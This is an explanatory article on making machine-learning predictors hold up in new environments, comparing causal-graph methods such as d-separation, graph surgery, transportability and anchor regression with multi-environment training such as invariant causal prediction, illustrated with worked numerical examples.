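# Causal graphs or training across environments: two ways to make machine-learning models work on unfamiliar data

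## What are the two approaches, and what counts as success in a new environment?

Supervised machine learning fits a rule that predicts one quantity, the target, from other quantities, the features. A hospital might use a patient's age, laboratory results and type of insurance to predict whether the patient will return within thirty days. Such a rule usually works on new patients at the same hospital but often works less well at another. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) mentions a system for detecting the eye disease diabetic retinopathy whose accuracy depended on socio-economic factors in clinics in Thailand.

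Two of the remedies researchers have tried use ideas about cause and effect. One is to draw a diagram of what causes what and build the predictor from it. The other is to skip the diagram and train the model on data from several hospitals (or countries, or camera sites) in a way that discourages it from using patterns that differ from place to place.

### Environments and ordinary training

An environment is a setting with its own distribution of data, such as one hospital or one country. Many papers use the word "domain" instead. A held-out environment is one that researchers use only for testing.

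*Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) illustrates the problem with a translation program trained on United Nations documents. If the test data are other United Nations documents, the program has to generalise in-distribution, which classical statistical theory covers. If the test data are requests from ordinary users, with more colloquial phrases and sentences of different lengths, it has to generalise out of distribution. No method can do this without assumptions, because the test data might be unrelated to the training data. The two approaches differ mainly in which assumptions they need and where those assumptions come from.

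Ordinary training is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). A predictor's risk in an environment is its expected loss there, where the loss is a penalty for wrong predictions, such as the squared error. ERM pools the training data and picks the predictor with the smallest average loss on the pool. This is hard to improve on for in-distribution problems. Arjovsky notes that, once there is enough data, no algorithm generalises better without making assumptions about the distribution. The same argument applies to new environments if they are drawn at random from the same population as the training environments and if average error is what matters. Neither condition is safe to assume when a model is trained on data from three hospitals and used at a fourth that differs from them systematically.

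ERM can fail in a new environment because it uses any feature that predicts the target in training. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a classifier for photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, so the classifier can reach a low training error by relying on the ground, but it then fails on cows at the beach. The ground is a spurious feature, one that predicts the target in training through a relation that can change elsewhere. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, with 80% of the cows on grass in one and 90% in the other. This difference suggests that grass is an unreliable predictor, but pooling the photographs hides the difference.

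### Why a cause may be a safer guide than a symptom

To say which relations ought to last, researchers need a description of how the data came about. The usual one is a structural causal model. It has one assignment for every variable,

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ),

where PAᵢ stands for the parents of Xᵢ, the variables that directly cause it, and Uᵢ is a noise term for everything left unexplained. In the simplest version the noise terms are independent of one another. The causal graph is the picture of these assignments, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects and no cycles. The causal parents of the target are the variables whose arrows point into it. An anti-causal feature sits at the other end of an arrow: the target causes it, as a disease causes a symptom.

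Each assignment describes a mechanism, and an intervention changes one or more of these mechanisms. A hard intervention sets a variable to a constant, whereas a soft one changes the function or the noise. An intervention can be unintentional, as when a hospital buys a new scanner and changes the mechanism behind its image measurements. A model trained before the purchase then receives data from a new distribution. The variables whose mechanisms differ between the training and test environments form the shift set.

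Schölkopf and colleagues use weather stations to explain why a mechanism may stay fixed while its inputs change. Stations in Austria and Switzerland are at different altitudes, so the distribution of altitude, P(A), differs between the countries, and so does the joint distribution of altitude A and average temperature T. But the distribution of temperature at a given altitude, P(T | A), should be nearly the same in both, since it reflects the physics of the atmosphere. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of altitude at a given temperature, P(A | T), depends on both P(T | A) and P(A), so the same cold reading suggests a higher altitude in a country with more high stations. A rule learned in Austria should therefore carry over to Switzerland if it predicts temperature from altitude, but not if it predicts altitude from temperature.

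This idea generalizes to the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that changing one mechanism doesn't change the others. Schölkopf and colleagues add the hypothesis that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in only a few mechanisms. If a new environment doesn't change the target's mechanism, the distribution of the target given all its causal parents stays the same, however much the distribution of the parents changes. The parents are then an invariant feature set, meaning that the target has the same conditional distribution given those features in every environment considered. There can be other invariant sets, such as the parents plus a symptom whose mechanism also stays the same.

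Researchers disagree about how often real mechanisms behave like this. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, point out that social scientists see little reason to expect them to, and cite evidence that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California. Missing variables are a separate problem. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, stress that in theory a mechanism is stable when all its inputs are included, but a dataset seldom records every cause of the target. If an unrecorded cause varies from one hospital to the next, the relation between the recorded causes and the target can vary too.

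### Explicit and implicit use of causal knowledge

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call one of the two approaches explicit causal integration. It represents causal structure directly, typically as a structural causal model or a causal graph. Given a graph, the developer trains the model to satisfy constraints derived from it, for instance that its predictions must not respond to a certain variable. An explicit causal model is thus a predictor whose features or constraints come from a stated graph. This makes it easy to audit, since a reviewer can trace a fault to a particular variable or arrow, but the predictor is only as good as the graph.

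Implicit causal integration does not use G. Instead, the developer encourages causal behaviour through means such as the training objective, diverse data and a preference for sparse models. The branch that matters most for unfamiliar hospitals and countries is implicit multi-environment training, which uses data from several environments and an objective, or deliberate changes to the data, meant to discourage the model from relying on unstable correlations. Binkyte and colleagues describe the implicit approach as flexible but acknowledge that its formal guarantees are weaker. It also depends on assumptions. If every training environment has the same hidden confounder (an unrecorded common cause of a feature and the target), a spurious correlation will look stable and the model may rely on it.

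The two approaches are the ends of a scale, and many systems combine both. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) defines the scale precisely by which feature sets might be invariant, given what a person knows. Its example is skin cancer, with two causes and two symptoms as features. The causes and the first symptom shift between the training population and the new one, while the second symptom and the disease's mechanism do not. Four features make sixteen possible feature sets, and a person's knowledge reduces the number that might be invariant.

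| What the developer has | Feature sets still in play |
|---|---|
| The graph and the shift set | One: both causes and the stable symptom |
| The graph alone | Four: both causes, with both symptoms, either one or neither |
| Part of the graph (one variable is known to be a cause) | At most eight: sets that contain the known cause |
| Environment labels (two training populations that differ only in the first cause) | Eight: sets that contain the first cause |
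| Nothing | All sixteen |

The counts for the graph assume that the developer at least knows that the disease's mechanism is unchanged. Explicit causal models belong in the top rows and ERM at the bottom. Multi-environment training starts from the labels but often also uses information from the row above. For example, in the hospital-readmission simulation by Binkyte and colleagues, the implicit method uses the knowledge that insurance type is a proxy for age.

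In the row for environment labels, data replaces some of the knowledge an expert would otherwise have to supply. Someone can find the eight sets by comparing the two training populations, without drawing any arrows in a causal graph. However, the comparison cannot determine which of the eight will work in the new population. The set that contains only the first cause passes the test in training but fails in the new population, because the second cause also shifts and the model leaves it out.

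### Three measures of success

Studies of the two approaches report different quantities, and a predictor can do well on one and badly on another.

The simplest measure of success is accuracy in the held-out environment, meaning the share of correct predictions there, or the average error if the target is a number. A hospital about to adopt the model would want to know this.

The shift gap is accuracy in the test environment minus accuracy in the training environments. A model that scores 90% in training and 85% in the new hospital has a gap of −5 percentage points, and values closer to zero mean a smaller loss. Nastl and Hardt treat performance in a new environment as the sum of training performance and the gap, which shows why the gap alone misleads. A model that ignores its inputs and always predicts the most common label may have almost no gap, because it has no predictive skill to lose.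 On one of their sixteen tasks, predicting deaths in hospital, models restricted to causal features had a better gap than models with all the features because they predicted the majority label.

Worst-case risk is the largest expected error over a stated family of environments. In the notation of Arjovsky and colleagues, a predictor f has the worst-case risk

R(f) = max Rₑ(f), taken over all environments e in the family,

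where Rₑ(f) is its risk in environment e. The family normally contains environments that nobody has observed, so this is a quantity for theorems more than for benchmarks. A test in one held-out hospital yields only a lower bound on it. Arjovsky is frank about its drawbacks. One very noisy environment can dominate the maximum and hide the fact that one of two predictors is clearly worse everywhere else. An average weighted by how likely each environment is would avoid this, but developers can rarely write those probabilities down, and the sums would often be intractable.

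The theoretical case for causal predictors concerns worst-case risk. If the features include all the causal parents, and a new environment may change the features by any amount but leaves the target's mechanism unchanged, then the predictor built on the true causal coefficients has the smallest worst-case risk. Nastl and Hardt present this result and do not dispute it. Their experiments measure held-out accuracy and the shift gap, neither of which the theorem covers.

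### A worked example

A model with two features is enough to see the measures come apart. It has the same arrows as an example that Arjovsky and colleagues use, X₁ → Y → X₂. The cause X₁ produces the target, and the target produces X₂, which plays the part of a symptom:

Y = X₁ + N, where the noise N has variance 4

X₂ = Y + M, where the noise M has variance v

All the noise has mean zero, and M is independent of N and X₁. In the training environment v = 1. There X₂ is a reading of Y with error variance 1, and X₁ amounts to a reading with error variance 4. The best linear combination weights each by the inverse of its variance, 1 against 1/4, which gives

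prediction = 0.2 X₁ + 0.8 X₂.

Its mistake is 0.8 M − 0.2 N, so its expected squared error is 0.64 v + 0.04 × 4 = 0.64 v + 0.16, which is 0.8 at v = 1. The causal predictor uses only X₁. Its mistake is −N, so its expected squared error is 4 for any v. On the training data, its error is five times as large, so ERM would never choose it.

Now suppose the symptom is noisier in the new environment. The last column of the table gives the error, 4v/(4 + v), of a predictor refitted with data from that environment.

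| Variance v of the symptom's noise | Both features, weights from training | Cause only | Both features, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | 0.80 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 2.72 | 4 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 4 | 2.40 |
| 25 | 16.16 | 4 | 3.45 |

The two fixed predictors have equal error at v = 6, when the symptom is six times noisier than in training. Up to that point, the predictor that relies on the symptom is no worse than the causal predictor, but at v = 25 its error is four times as large.

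In the row v = 4, the predictor with both features has a lower held-out error than the causal predictor, 2.72 against 4. But it has the larger shift gap, because its error has risen by 1.92 and the causal predictor's has not changed. Worst-case risk depends on which values of v the family includes. If v can grow without limit, so can the error of the predictor with both features, and the causal predictor is the better choice. If v can never exceed 5, the worst-case error with both features is 3.36, still below the causal predictor's 4.

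So in every environment, the causal predictor is less accurate than a predictor refitted there, whose error is always below 4 because X₂ always carries some information about Y. The causal predictor does better only against predictors whose weights are already fixed, and only when the shift is large enough. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point when it describes causal parameters as solving a worst-case problem but says they can predict conservatively. The paper's method is a compromise between ordinary least squares and a standard technique for estimating causal effects.

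A break-even point also appears in a numerical version of the skin-cancer example, in which Kostin and colleagues shift the two causes and the first symptom by an amount t. The model with all four features has a squared error of 1/3 + t²/9. The model with only the causes has an error of 1, and adding the symptom that does not shift lowers it to 1/2. The full model is the best of the three until t reaches about 1.22, and it becomes worse than the causes-only model once t passes about 2.45. Besides using only the causes or every feature, one can therefore add a stable symptom to the causes, which lowers the error at no risk.

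Machlanski and colleagues ran a small simulation with a harsher shift, in which the coefficients of the features they call non-causal change sign between training and test. The causal predictor did better with the sign change and worse without it. But their equation generates the target from those features, so a strict reader would call them causes with an unstable effect. The simulation is therefore better evidence about unstable coefficients than about the direction of the arrows in a causal graph.

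One kind of shift reverses the result of the worked example. Suppose the symptom behaves as it did in training, with v = 1, but the variance of the target's own noise N grows from 4 to 16. This might happen if the new hospital's patients differ in some unrecorded way. The causal predictor's error then rises to 16, while the error of the predictor that also uses the symptom rises only from 0.8 to 1.28.

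## How is a predictor built from a causal graph, and what does it guarantee?

A developer can use a causal graph to choose stable features before seeing any data from the new environment. The developer draws the graph, marks the variables whose mechanisms differ between environments, and tests each candidate feature set against the marked graph. The predictor is an ordinary regression fitted to the training data using a feature set that passes.

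### Marking what shifts

An extra node, s, marks the shift set, with an arrow to every variable in it. A causal graph with such a node is called a selection diagram. In *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2018), an arrow from s to a variable means that the variable's mechanism may vary arbitrarily between environments. The developer therefore has to know which mechanisms might differ in a new hospital, but not by how much.

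The missing arrows in a selection diagram are its strong claims. A developer who draws no arrow from s to a symptom is claiming that the disease produces this symptom in the same way wherever the model will run. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, introduced these diagrams to decide when the results of an experiment carry over to another population. They complain that researchers readily list threats to generalization but rarely state the assumptions that would justify it, because an explicit assumption invites criticism. A selection diagram does make these assumptions explicit, so critics can challenge them.

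### The d-separation test

The rule for reading off a graph which feature sets are invariant, or stable, is called d-separation.

Take any path between s and the target Y, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A collider is a variable on the path where two arrows meet head to head, as X does in s → X ← Y. A feature set blocks the path in either of two cases:

- it contains a variable on the path that is not a collider
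- the path has a collider, and the set contains neither that collider nor anything the collider affects, directly or through other variables

A set of features d-separates s from Y if it blocks every path between them. The distribution of Y given those features is then the same in every environment the diagram covers. The distribution can also stay the same without d-separation if two changes happen to cancel out, but this is not reliable.

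| Path | What the feature set must do to block it |
|---|---|
| s → X → Y | Include X |
| s → X ← Y | Leave out X and everything X affects |
| s → W → X ← Y | Leave out X and everything it affects, or include W |

X is a collider if, for example, it is a measurement from a scan that depends on both the disease and the scanner. The type of scanner alone is no evidence about the disease. It becomes evidence once we know the measurement is high, because a scanner that reads high would explain the measurement without any disease. A model that uses the measurement therefore learns a relationship that depends partly on the old scanner. In the last row, W could be a scanner setting that the hospital records. A model that has both the setting and the measurement can correct for the setting, so the pair is stable even though the measurement alone is not.

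### The test on the skin-cancer graph

In the skin-cancer example of Kostin and colleagues, let X₁ and X₂ be the two causes of the disease Y, X₃ the symptom that shifts because the new population has different skin tones, and X₄ the symptom that stays stable. Both causes also shift, so s has arrows to X₁, X₂ and X₃. Assume the developer knows all this.

Three paths connect s to Y. The path s → X₁ → Y is open unless the feature set includes X₁, and s → X₂ → Y is open unless it includes X₂. The path s → X₃ ← Y is closed unless the set includes X₃. No path from s runs through X₄, so the developer may include it or not. Of the sixteen possible feature sets, two leave all three paths closed: {X₁, X₂} and {X₁, X₂, X₄}.

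A set can pass the test and still be useless for prediction. If X₃ were the only variable to shift, all eight sets without X₃ would pass, including the empty set, which amounts to predicting the average rate of skin cancer for everyone. So after the test, the developer still has to choose the most accurate stable set.

### The largest invariant set and the stable blanket

When there are no hidden common causes and the target's own mechanism does not shift, you can find the largest invariant set by starting with all the features and deleting every child of the target that shifts, along with everything those children affect. On the skin-cancer graph, this deletes X₃ and leaves {X₁, X₂, X₄}.

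Some of the remaining features may be redundant. Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, define the stable blanket as the smallest subset of them that makes the rest uninformative about the target. They prove that it consists of the target's parents, its remaining children, and the other parents of those children. Like the scanner setting, these other parents help to interpret a symptom that has more than one cause. Kostin and colleagues use the name "stable blanket" for the full set of remaining features, which gives the same predictions with unlimited data.

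If nothing shifts, the stable blanket is the whole Markov blanket, the smallest set of features that makes all the others redundant for prediction. If every variable except the target shifts, it shrinks to the causal parents. Using only the parents is therefore right when no other feature can be trusted, but otherwise it wastes information. The waste grows with the number of stable symptoms. In the numerical version of the skin-cancer example, using one stable symptom alongside the parents halves the squared error, and using nine equally noisy ones would cut it to a tenth.

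If there are hidden common causes, there may be several largest sets, none of which contains another. Kostin and colleagues cite a result that with d features there can be as many as 2^(d/4) such sets. For forty features that is 1,024 sets, even when the graph and the shift set are fully known.

### Graph surgery, for when no useful feature set is stable

Sometimes the only set of features that passes is the empty set. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of a tool that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which the records omit, causes cancer and leads doctors to prescribe aspirin, because smokers are at risk of heart disease. Hospitals differ in how readily they prescribe aspirin to smokers, so the graph has an arrow from s to aspirin.

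Aspirin is a collider on the path s → aspirin ← smoking → cancer, so including aspirin opens the path. Including chest pain also opens it, because aspirin affects chest pain. The developer can't close the path by including smoking, because nobody recorded it. The only stable prediction of the ordinary kind is therefore the overall rate of cancer.

Graph surgery gets more out of the same records. It predicts as if someone had set each patient's aspirin use from outside, without regard to smoking. In the graph, this means cutting every arrow into aspirin, including the one from s. In the notation of causal inference, do(aspirin) stands for such an intervention, and the predictor is

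P(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)) ∝ P(cancer) × P(pain | cancer, aspirin).

Neither factor on the right depends on the prescription policy, and the developer can estimate both from the training data.

As an invented example, suppose 10% of patients at the training hospital have cancer, but 20% of those on aspirin do, because that hospital gives aspirin mainly to smokers. Among patients on aspirin, 60% of those with cancer have chest pain, as do 5% of those without cancer. For a patient on aspirin who has chest pain, an ordinary model uses the 20% rate, compares 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 with 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, and gives a 75% chance of cancer. Surgery uses the 10% rate, compares 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 with 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, and gives 57%. The ordinary model's answer is correct at the training hospital, but surgery's is correct at a new hospital that prescribes aspirin without regard to smoking. Surgery gives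 the same answer at every hospital, so it is less accurate than the ordinary model at the training hospital.

The full algorithm works on any selection diagram. It considers interventions on all the variables that s points to, combined with each possible subset of the other features. Because of hidden variables, some of the resulting distributions can't be computed from training data, so an existing procedure called the ID algorithm identifies the ones that can. The surgery algorithm fits those and keeps the one with the lowest error on validation data from the training environments. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that any predictor it returns is stable, and that if it fails, no stable predictor of this type exists. They also prove that it succeeds whenever some ordinary feature set is stable, and in some other cases. It can also handle a target whose own mechanism shifts, by using how the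 target affects its symptoms and ignoring how common the target is.

They simulated the aspirin example, trained the models on ten environments, and tested them while varying how strongly smoking affected aspirin use. Surgery's error stayed flat and was lower than the average-rate prediction's. Ordinary least squares was the most accurate close to the training environments, but its error grew quickly further away. These results match the theory, but the simulation used the true graph. On real bike-rental records, where they had to guess the graph, surgery had the lowest error of four methods in three of eight held-out seasons.

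The predictor that uses all the stable information does not always have the smallest worst-case risk, as Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) show in *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*. It can fall short when the target affects a shifting variable and also directly affects something downstream of that variable. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and doctors choose between an accurate test, which is right 90% of the time, and a worthless one. Their choice may depend on how ill the patient looks, and the way they choose shifts between hospitals. The predictor built by graph surgery accounts for which test produced each result. Suppose one hospital gives all its healthy patients the accurate test and all its sick patients the worthless one. The sick get a prediction of 10%, as they would with no test, but a tenth of the healthy get a false positive and a prediction of 50%. The mean squared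 error is 0.104, whereas predicting 10% for everybody would give 0.09.

Liu and colleagues prove that using all the stable information is optimal if the graph lacks this pattern. If the graph has it, they estimate each candidate's worst-case error by training a neural network to find the most damaging way for the shifting variables to behave. They also criticize the surgery algorithm's selection step, because error on validation data from the training environments is a poor guide to which stable predictor has the smallest worst-case error.

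### Transportability

Surgery discards whatever shifts, but a developer who has some data from the new environment can measure what has shifted and put it back. Pearl and Bareinboim address this case in their theory of transportability. They ask whether a causal effect measured by experiment in one population can be worked out for a second population where only observation is possible.

Suppose a treatment raises recovery by 10 percentage points in the young and 2 in the old. In a trial where half the patients are young, the average effect is 6 points. If the new city differs only in its ages and 20% of its patients are young, the effect there is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 points. The effects within each age group come from the trial and the ages come from the new city:

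P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z), summed over the age groups z,

where the star marks the new population.

The right formula depends on the graph. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) compares this example with one where the study records only a variable that depends on age, and where the populations have the same age distribution but differ in how that variable depends on age. The two situations can look alike in the data, because in both the recorded variable has a different distribution in the new city. But in the second, the original 6 points carry over unchanged, and reweighting would introduce an error. The paper states the general condition using the do-calculus, three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(·). An effect is transportable if the rules can turn it into an expression in which s appears only in terms without a do(·), which can be estimated by observing the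 new population. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) adds a graphical criterion that determines, for any selection diagram, whether an effect is transportable.

The same kind of recombination would help in the aspirin example. Suppose the new hospital provides records of pain and aspirin but no diagnoses. If a share q of its aspirin patients have cancer, then 0.6q + 0.05(1 − q) of them will be in pain. A pain rate of 10.5% implies that q is 10%, and a rate of 16% implies 20%. Knowing q, the developer can make the best prediction for the new hospital, which is 57% in the first case and 75% in the second.

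When the training data and the selection diagram do not determine a quantity in a new environment exactly, they may still bound it. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) uses them to bound the worst-case risk of a given classifier. In one of its examples, a classifier that is neither the causal predictor nor the ERM solution performs almost optimally in every environment. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) applies the idea to a hidden common cause whose distribution differs between environments, and trains a predictor against the worst of the plausible new distributions.

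### The worst-case theorem

*Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) gives the main guarantee for predictors of this kind. Let S be an invariant feature set, and let f be the predictor that outputs the expected value of Y given the features in S. No continuous function of all the features has a smaller worst-case squared error than f over the set of all possible environments in which the distribution of Y given S is the same as in training.

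For any rival predictor g that also uses features outside S, and any environment Q in the family, we can construct a second environment P where S and Y have the same joint distribution as in Q but the outside features are noise independent of both. P is also in the family because Y still depends on S in the same way. The outside features don't help predict Y in P, so g can do no better there than f. The error of f is the same in P as in Q because f doesn't use those features. So for every environment Q, there is an environment in the family where g's error is at least as large as f's error in Q.

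If the target's mechanism never changes, its causal parents form an invariant set, so the theorem applies to them. In a linear model, the predictor's coefficients are then the causal ones. In the worked example, X₁ → Y → X₂, the symptom X₂ must get zero weight because its noise can grow without limit. With X₂ left out, a weight b on the cause X₁ gives an error of (1 − b)² Var(X₁) + 4. If Var(X₁) can also grow without limit, the error stays bounded only when b = 1, the causal coefficient.

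The larger set {X₁, X₂, X₄} from the skin-cancer graph is also invariant, so the theorem covers it too. The two sets are optimal over different families. The parents alone are the best choice if the mechanism of X₄ might change, and the larger set is better if it can't.

For the causal coefficients, the theorem needs several assumptions:

- The target's own mechanism is the same in every environment. This includes its noise.
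- The features include all the causal parents.
- No hidden variable affects both the target and the features. Otherwise a regression on the parents does not recover the causal coefficients, even with unlimited data.
- New environments may change the features arbitrarily. If they can't, the guarantee still holds as an upper limit on the error, but some other predictor may have a lower one.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. Data from several training environments can show whether a set is invariant across them, but no test on training data can show whether it stays invariant in the new environment. The researchers doubt that anyone could prove anything useful without assuming that it does.

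The assumption about hidden variables is not always needed. In *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) let a hidden variable affect both the features and the target. They find that the true causal function still has the smallest worst-case risk if at least one environment in the family breaks the link between the hidden variable and the features. In linear models, it is also enough that the features can vary without limit in every direction. But the developer then needs a method other than regression to find the causal function. One option is to use an instrument, which is a variable that moves the features and has no other connection to the target. If the hidden variable itself shifts, the causal coefficients lose their advantage. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give an example in which ordinary least squares predicts better than the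 true causal coefficient at every size of such a shift.

### Bounded shifts and anchor regression

Real hospitals differ only within limits, and the causal predictor gives up accuracy for protection that may never be needed, as the previous section's break-even point showed. Rothenhäusler and colleagues' anchor regression lets the developer choose the amount of protection. It needs an anchor A, a variable that nothing else in the system affects and that accounts for some of the variation in the training data. The anchor can be a label for the hospital or the batch.

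Write r = Y − Xb for the prediction error with coefficients b, and P_A r for the part of it that a linear regression on the anchor can predict. If the anchor is a hospital label, P_A r is each hospital's average error. Anchor regression chooses the b that minimises

E[(r − P_A r)²] + γ E[(P_A r)²].

The first term is the error within hospitals, and the second penalises differences between them. With γ = 0, the method ignores differences between hospitals. With γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is ordinary least squares. As γ grows, the method puts more weight on making the average error equal across hospitals, and in the limit it becomes two-stage least squares, the standard way of estimating causal effects with an instrument.

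Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the penalised error equals the worst-case risk over a family of shifts. These shifts are in the directions in which the anchor moved the training data, and γ limits their squared size relative to training. For γ = 5, they can be up to √5 ≈ 2.2 times as strong as those in the training data. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) describes them as amplifications of the heterogeneity already in the training data.

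Their example has one feature and a hidden common cause H:

X = A + H + noise

Y = X + 2H + noise

The anchor A is +1 or −1 with equal probability, H and both noise terms have variance 1, and the causal coefficient of X is 1. Minimizing the objective gives b = 1 + 2/(2 + γ). This coefficient is 2 at γ = 0 and about 1.67 at γ = 1, which is ordinary least squares, and it approaches 1 as γ goes to infinity. In a new environment, a fixed shift t replaces A, and the expected squared error is (3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1 + (1 − b)² t².

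| γ | Coefficient b | Error at t = 1 (as in training) | Error at t = 1.8 | Error at t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4.00 | 6.24 | 28.00 |
| 1 (ordinary least squares) | 1.67 | 3.67 | 4.66 | 14.33 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.10 | 4.28 | 6.06 |
| Unlimited (causal coefficient) | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Ordinary least squares is the best of the four at the training shift, anchor regression with γ = 5 is best at t = 1.8, and the causal coefficient is best at t = 5. The causal coefficient becomes better than ordinary least squares at t = 2 and better than anchor regression with γ = 5 at about t = 3.5.

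Choosing γ means guessing how large future shifts will be. Christiansen and colleagues show that if the real shifts fall within the family the developer planned for, the minimax predictor for that family has a worst-case risk no higher than the causal function's. Overestimating the shifts therefore loses some accuracy but keeps this guarantee. If the developer underestimates them and the real shifts fall outside the family, the predictor's worst-case risk can be higher than the causal function's.

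Anchor regression is attractive because it doesn't require a causal graph, but its protection is narrower than the theorem's. It covers shifts in averages, and *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) extends it to other additive changes, such as a change in variance. It gives no protection against changes in directions in which the anchor never shifted the data. The anchor doesn't have to be a valid instrument. It may affect the target or the hidden variables directly, in which case the method also protects against shifts in those, but its estimate no longer approaches the causal coefficient as γ grows. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) likewise has an example in which the environment label serves as the anchor and the method fails to reach the causal coefficients however large γ becomes. This problem is common when there are few environments. Two hospitals, for example,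 provide only one difference in average error, which isn't enough to determine several coefficients.

### What a wrong arrow does

All the graph-based guarantees assume that the graph is right, but some errors in it do more harm than others. Adding an extra arrow to a correct graph can open paths but never close them, so any set of variables that passes the test on the graph with the extra arrow also passes on the true one. The predictor loses accuracy but remains stable. For example, if someone wrongly suspects that the symptom X₄ in the skin-cancer graph is unstable and draws an arrow to it from s, the procedure uses only the two causes and the prediction error doubles.

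A missing arrow is more dangerous. If the developer forgets the arrow from s to X₃, all four features pass the test. The resulting model looks excellent when nothing shifts, but it does worse than a model that uses only the causes once the shift is large enough. A missing arrow between ordinary variables can also make an unstable set pass. In the aspirin example, a developer who doesn't know that doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers will leave out the arrow from smoking to aspirin. The graph then lacks the troublesome path, so pain and aspirin together appear to be a stable set. The developer fits the ordinary model and tells patients at the new hospital that their chance of cancer is 75% when it is 57%.

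A reversed arrow can turn the test's verdict upside down. Take X₁ → Y → X₂ once more, in the version that Pfister and colleagues use:

Y = X₁ + noise

X₂ = Y + I + noise

Here X₁ and both noise terms have variance 1, and I is a constant that is zero in training and different in the new environment, so s points to X₂. On the true graph X₂ is a collider, and the developer must leave it out. If the developer mistakes the symptom for a cause and draws X₂ → Y, the path becomes s → X₂ → Y, and a set passes only if it includes X₂. Fitting both features then gives the prediction X₁/2 + X₂/2, whose expected squared error is 1/2 + I²/4. In training this is half the error of the correct predictor, so validation there would seem to support the wrong graph. At I = 4 the error is 4.5, against 1 for the predictor that uses only X₁.

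Data can expose some of these errors. The reversed graph implies that X₁ and X₂ are uncorrelated, as two separate causes of Y would be, but their correlation in training is about 0.58, so a developer who checked would know that something was wrong. If X₁ were missing from the records, the data could not reveal the error, because a linear relation between Y and X₂ with normally distributed noise looks the same in both directions. The arrows from s are even harder to verify because they concern an environment that has no labelled data yet. If it is unclear whether one of the arrows from s belongs in the graph, including it is safer.

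## How does training across several environments take the place of the graph?

A developer who cannot draw a causal graph may still have records from several hospitals, each labeled by hospital. These labels can partly replace the graph. The d-separation test uses a graph to find which relations are invariant. Multi-environment training reverses this reasoning. It keeps the relations that are the same in every training environment and treats them as likely mechanisms.

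Comparing environments works better for ruling relations out than for confirming them. If a symptom tracks a disease more closely at one hospital than at another, a third hospital may differ again. If it tracks the disease equally closely at both, the relation could be a mechanism, or the two hospitals could share some feature that is different at the third.

In the earlier two-feature example, Y = X₁ + N and X₂ = Y + M, where N has variance 4 and M has variance v. Suppose the developer has equal amounts of data from two hospitals, one with v = 1 and the other with v = 4.

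| Features used | Best weights at v = 1 | Best weights at v = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 |

The weight on X₂ varies by hospital, but the weight on X₁ does not when X₁ is the only predictor. Pooling the data hides this variation, because ERM then behaves as if v were 2.5, the average, and gives X₂ a single weight of 4/6.5, or about 0.62.

### Invariant causal prediction

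Invariant causal prediction (ICP) makes the comparison with statistical tests. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, test whether a single regression on a given feature set describes the target in every environment, with the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors. The procedure is:

1. Test every subset of the features, including the empty one.
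2. Discard the subsets that fail.
3. Report the features that belong to every remaining subset.

A simple version of the test fits one regression to the pooled data and checks whether its errors have the same mean and variance in every environment. In data from gene-knockout experiments, for example, the activity of the gene YMR321C varied more with knockouts than without, so the empty set of predictors failed. When the regression included the activity of another gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant, so the set containing only that gene passed.

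Taking the intersection protects against false positives. The true set of causes is one of the subsets tested, and a test at the 5% level rejects it at most 5% of the time. Whenever it isn't rejected, the intersection contains only features from that set. So with at least 95% probability, every feature ICP returns is a cause. This holds even if the environments are nearly identical, although ICP may then return no features.

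ICP reports no causes in the two-feature example. {X₂} and {X₁, X₂} fail because their coefficients differ between the hospitals. {X₁} passes, but so does the empty set, because only the symptom's noise has changed, so Y has the same distribution at both hospitals. The intersection of the two passing sets is empty. As Peters and colleagues note, interventions on the target's descendants only rule those variables out as causes. If the second hospital's patients also had higher values of X₁, the distribution of Y would change too, the empty set would fail, and ICP would report X₁.

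ICP is a cautious way to find causes, which isn't quite what a developer needs for prediction. The developer could instead use the most accurate subset that passes, which here is {X₁}.

The number of subsets doubles with every added feature. With 25 features there are about 34 million subsets, and Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective* that ICP and a similar method took more than half an hour. Peters and colleagues suggest capping the number of causes or discarding weak predictors first.

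ICP requires that no environment changes the target's own mechanism, including its noise, but nobody has to know which variables each environment does change. The basic version also requires that no hidden variable affects both the target and its causes.

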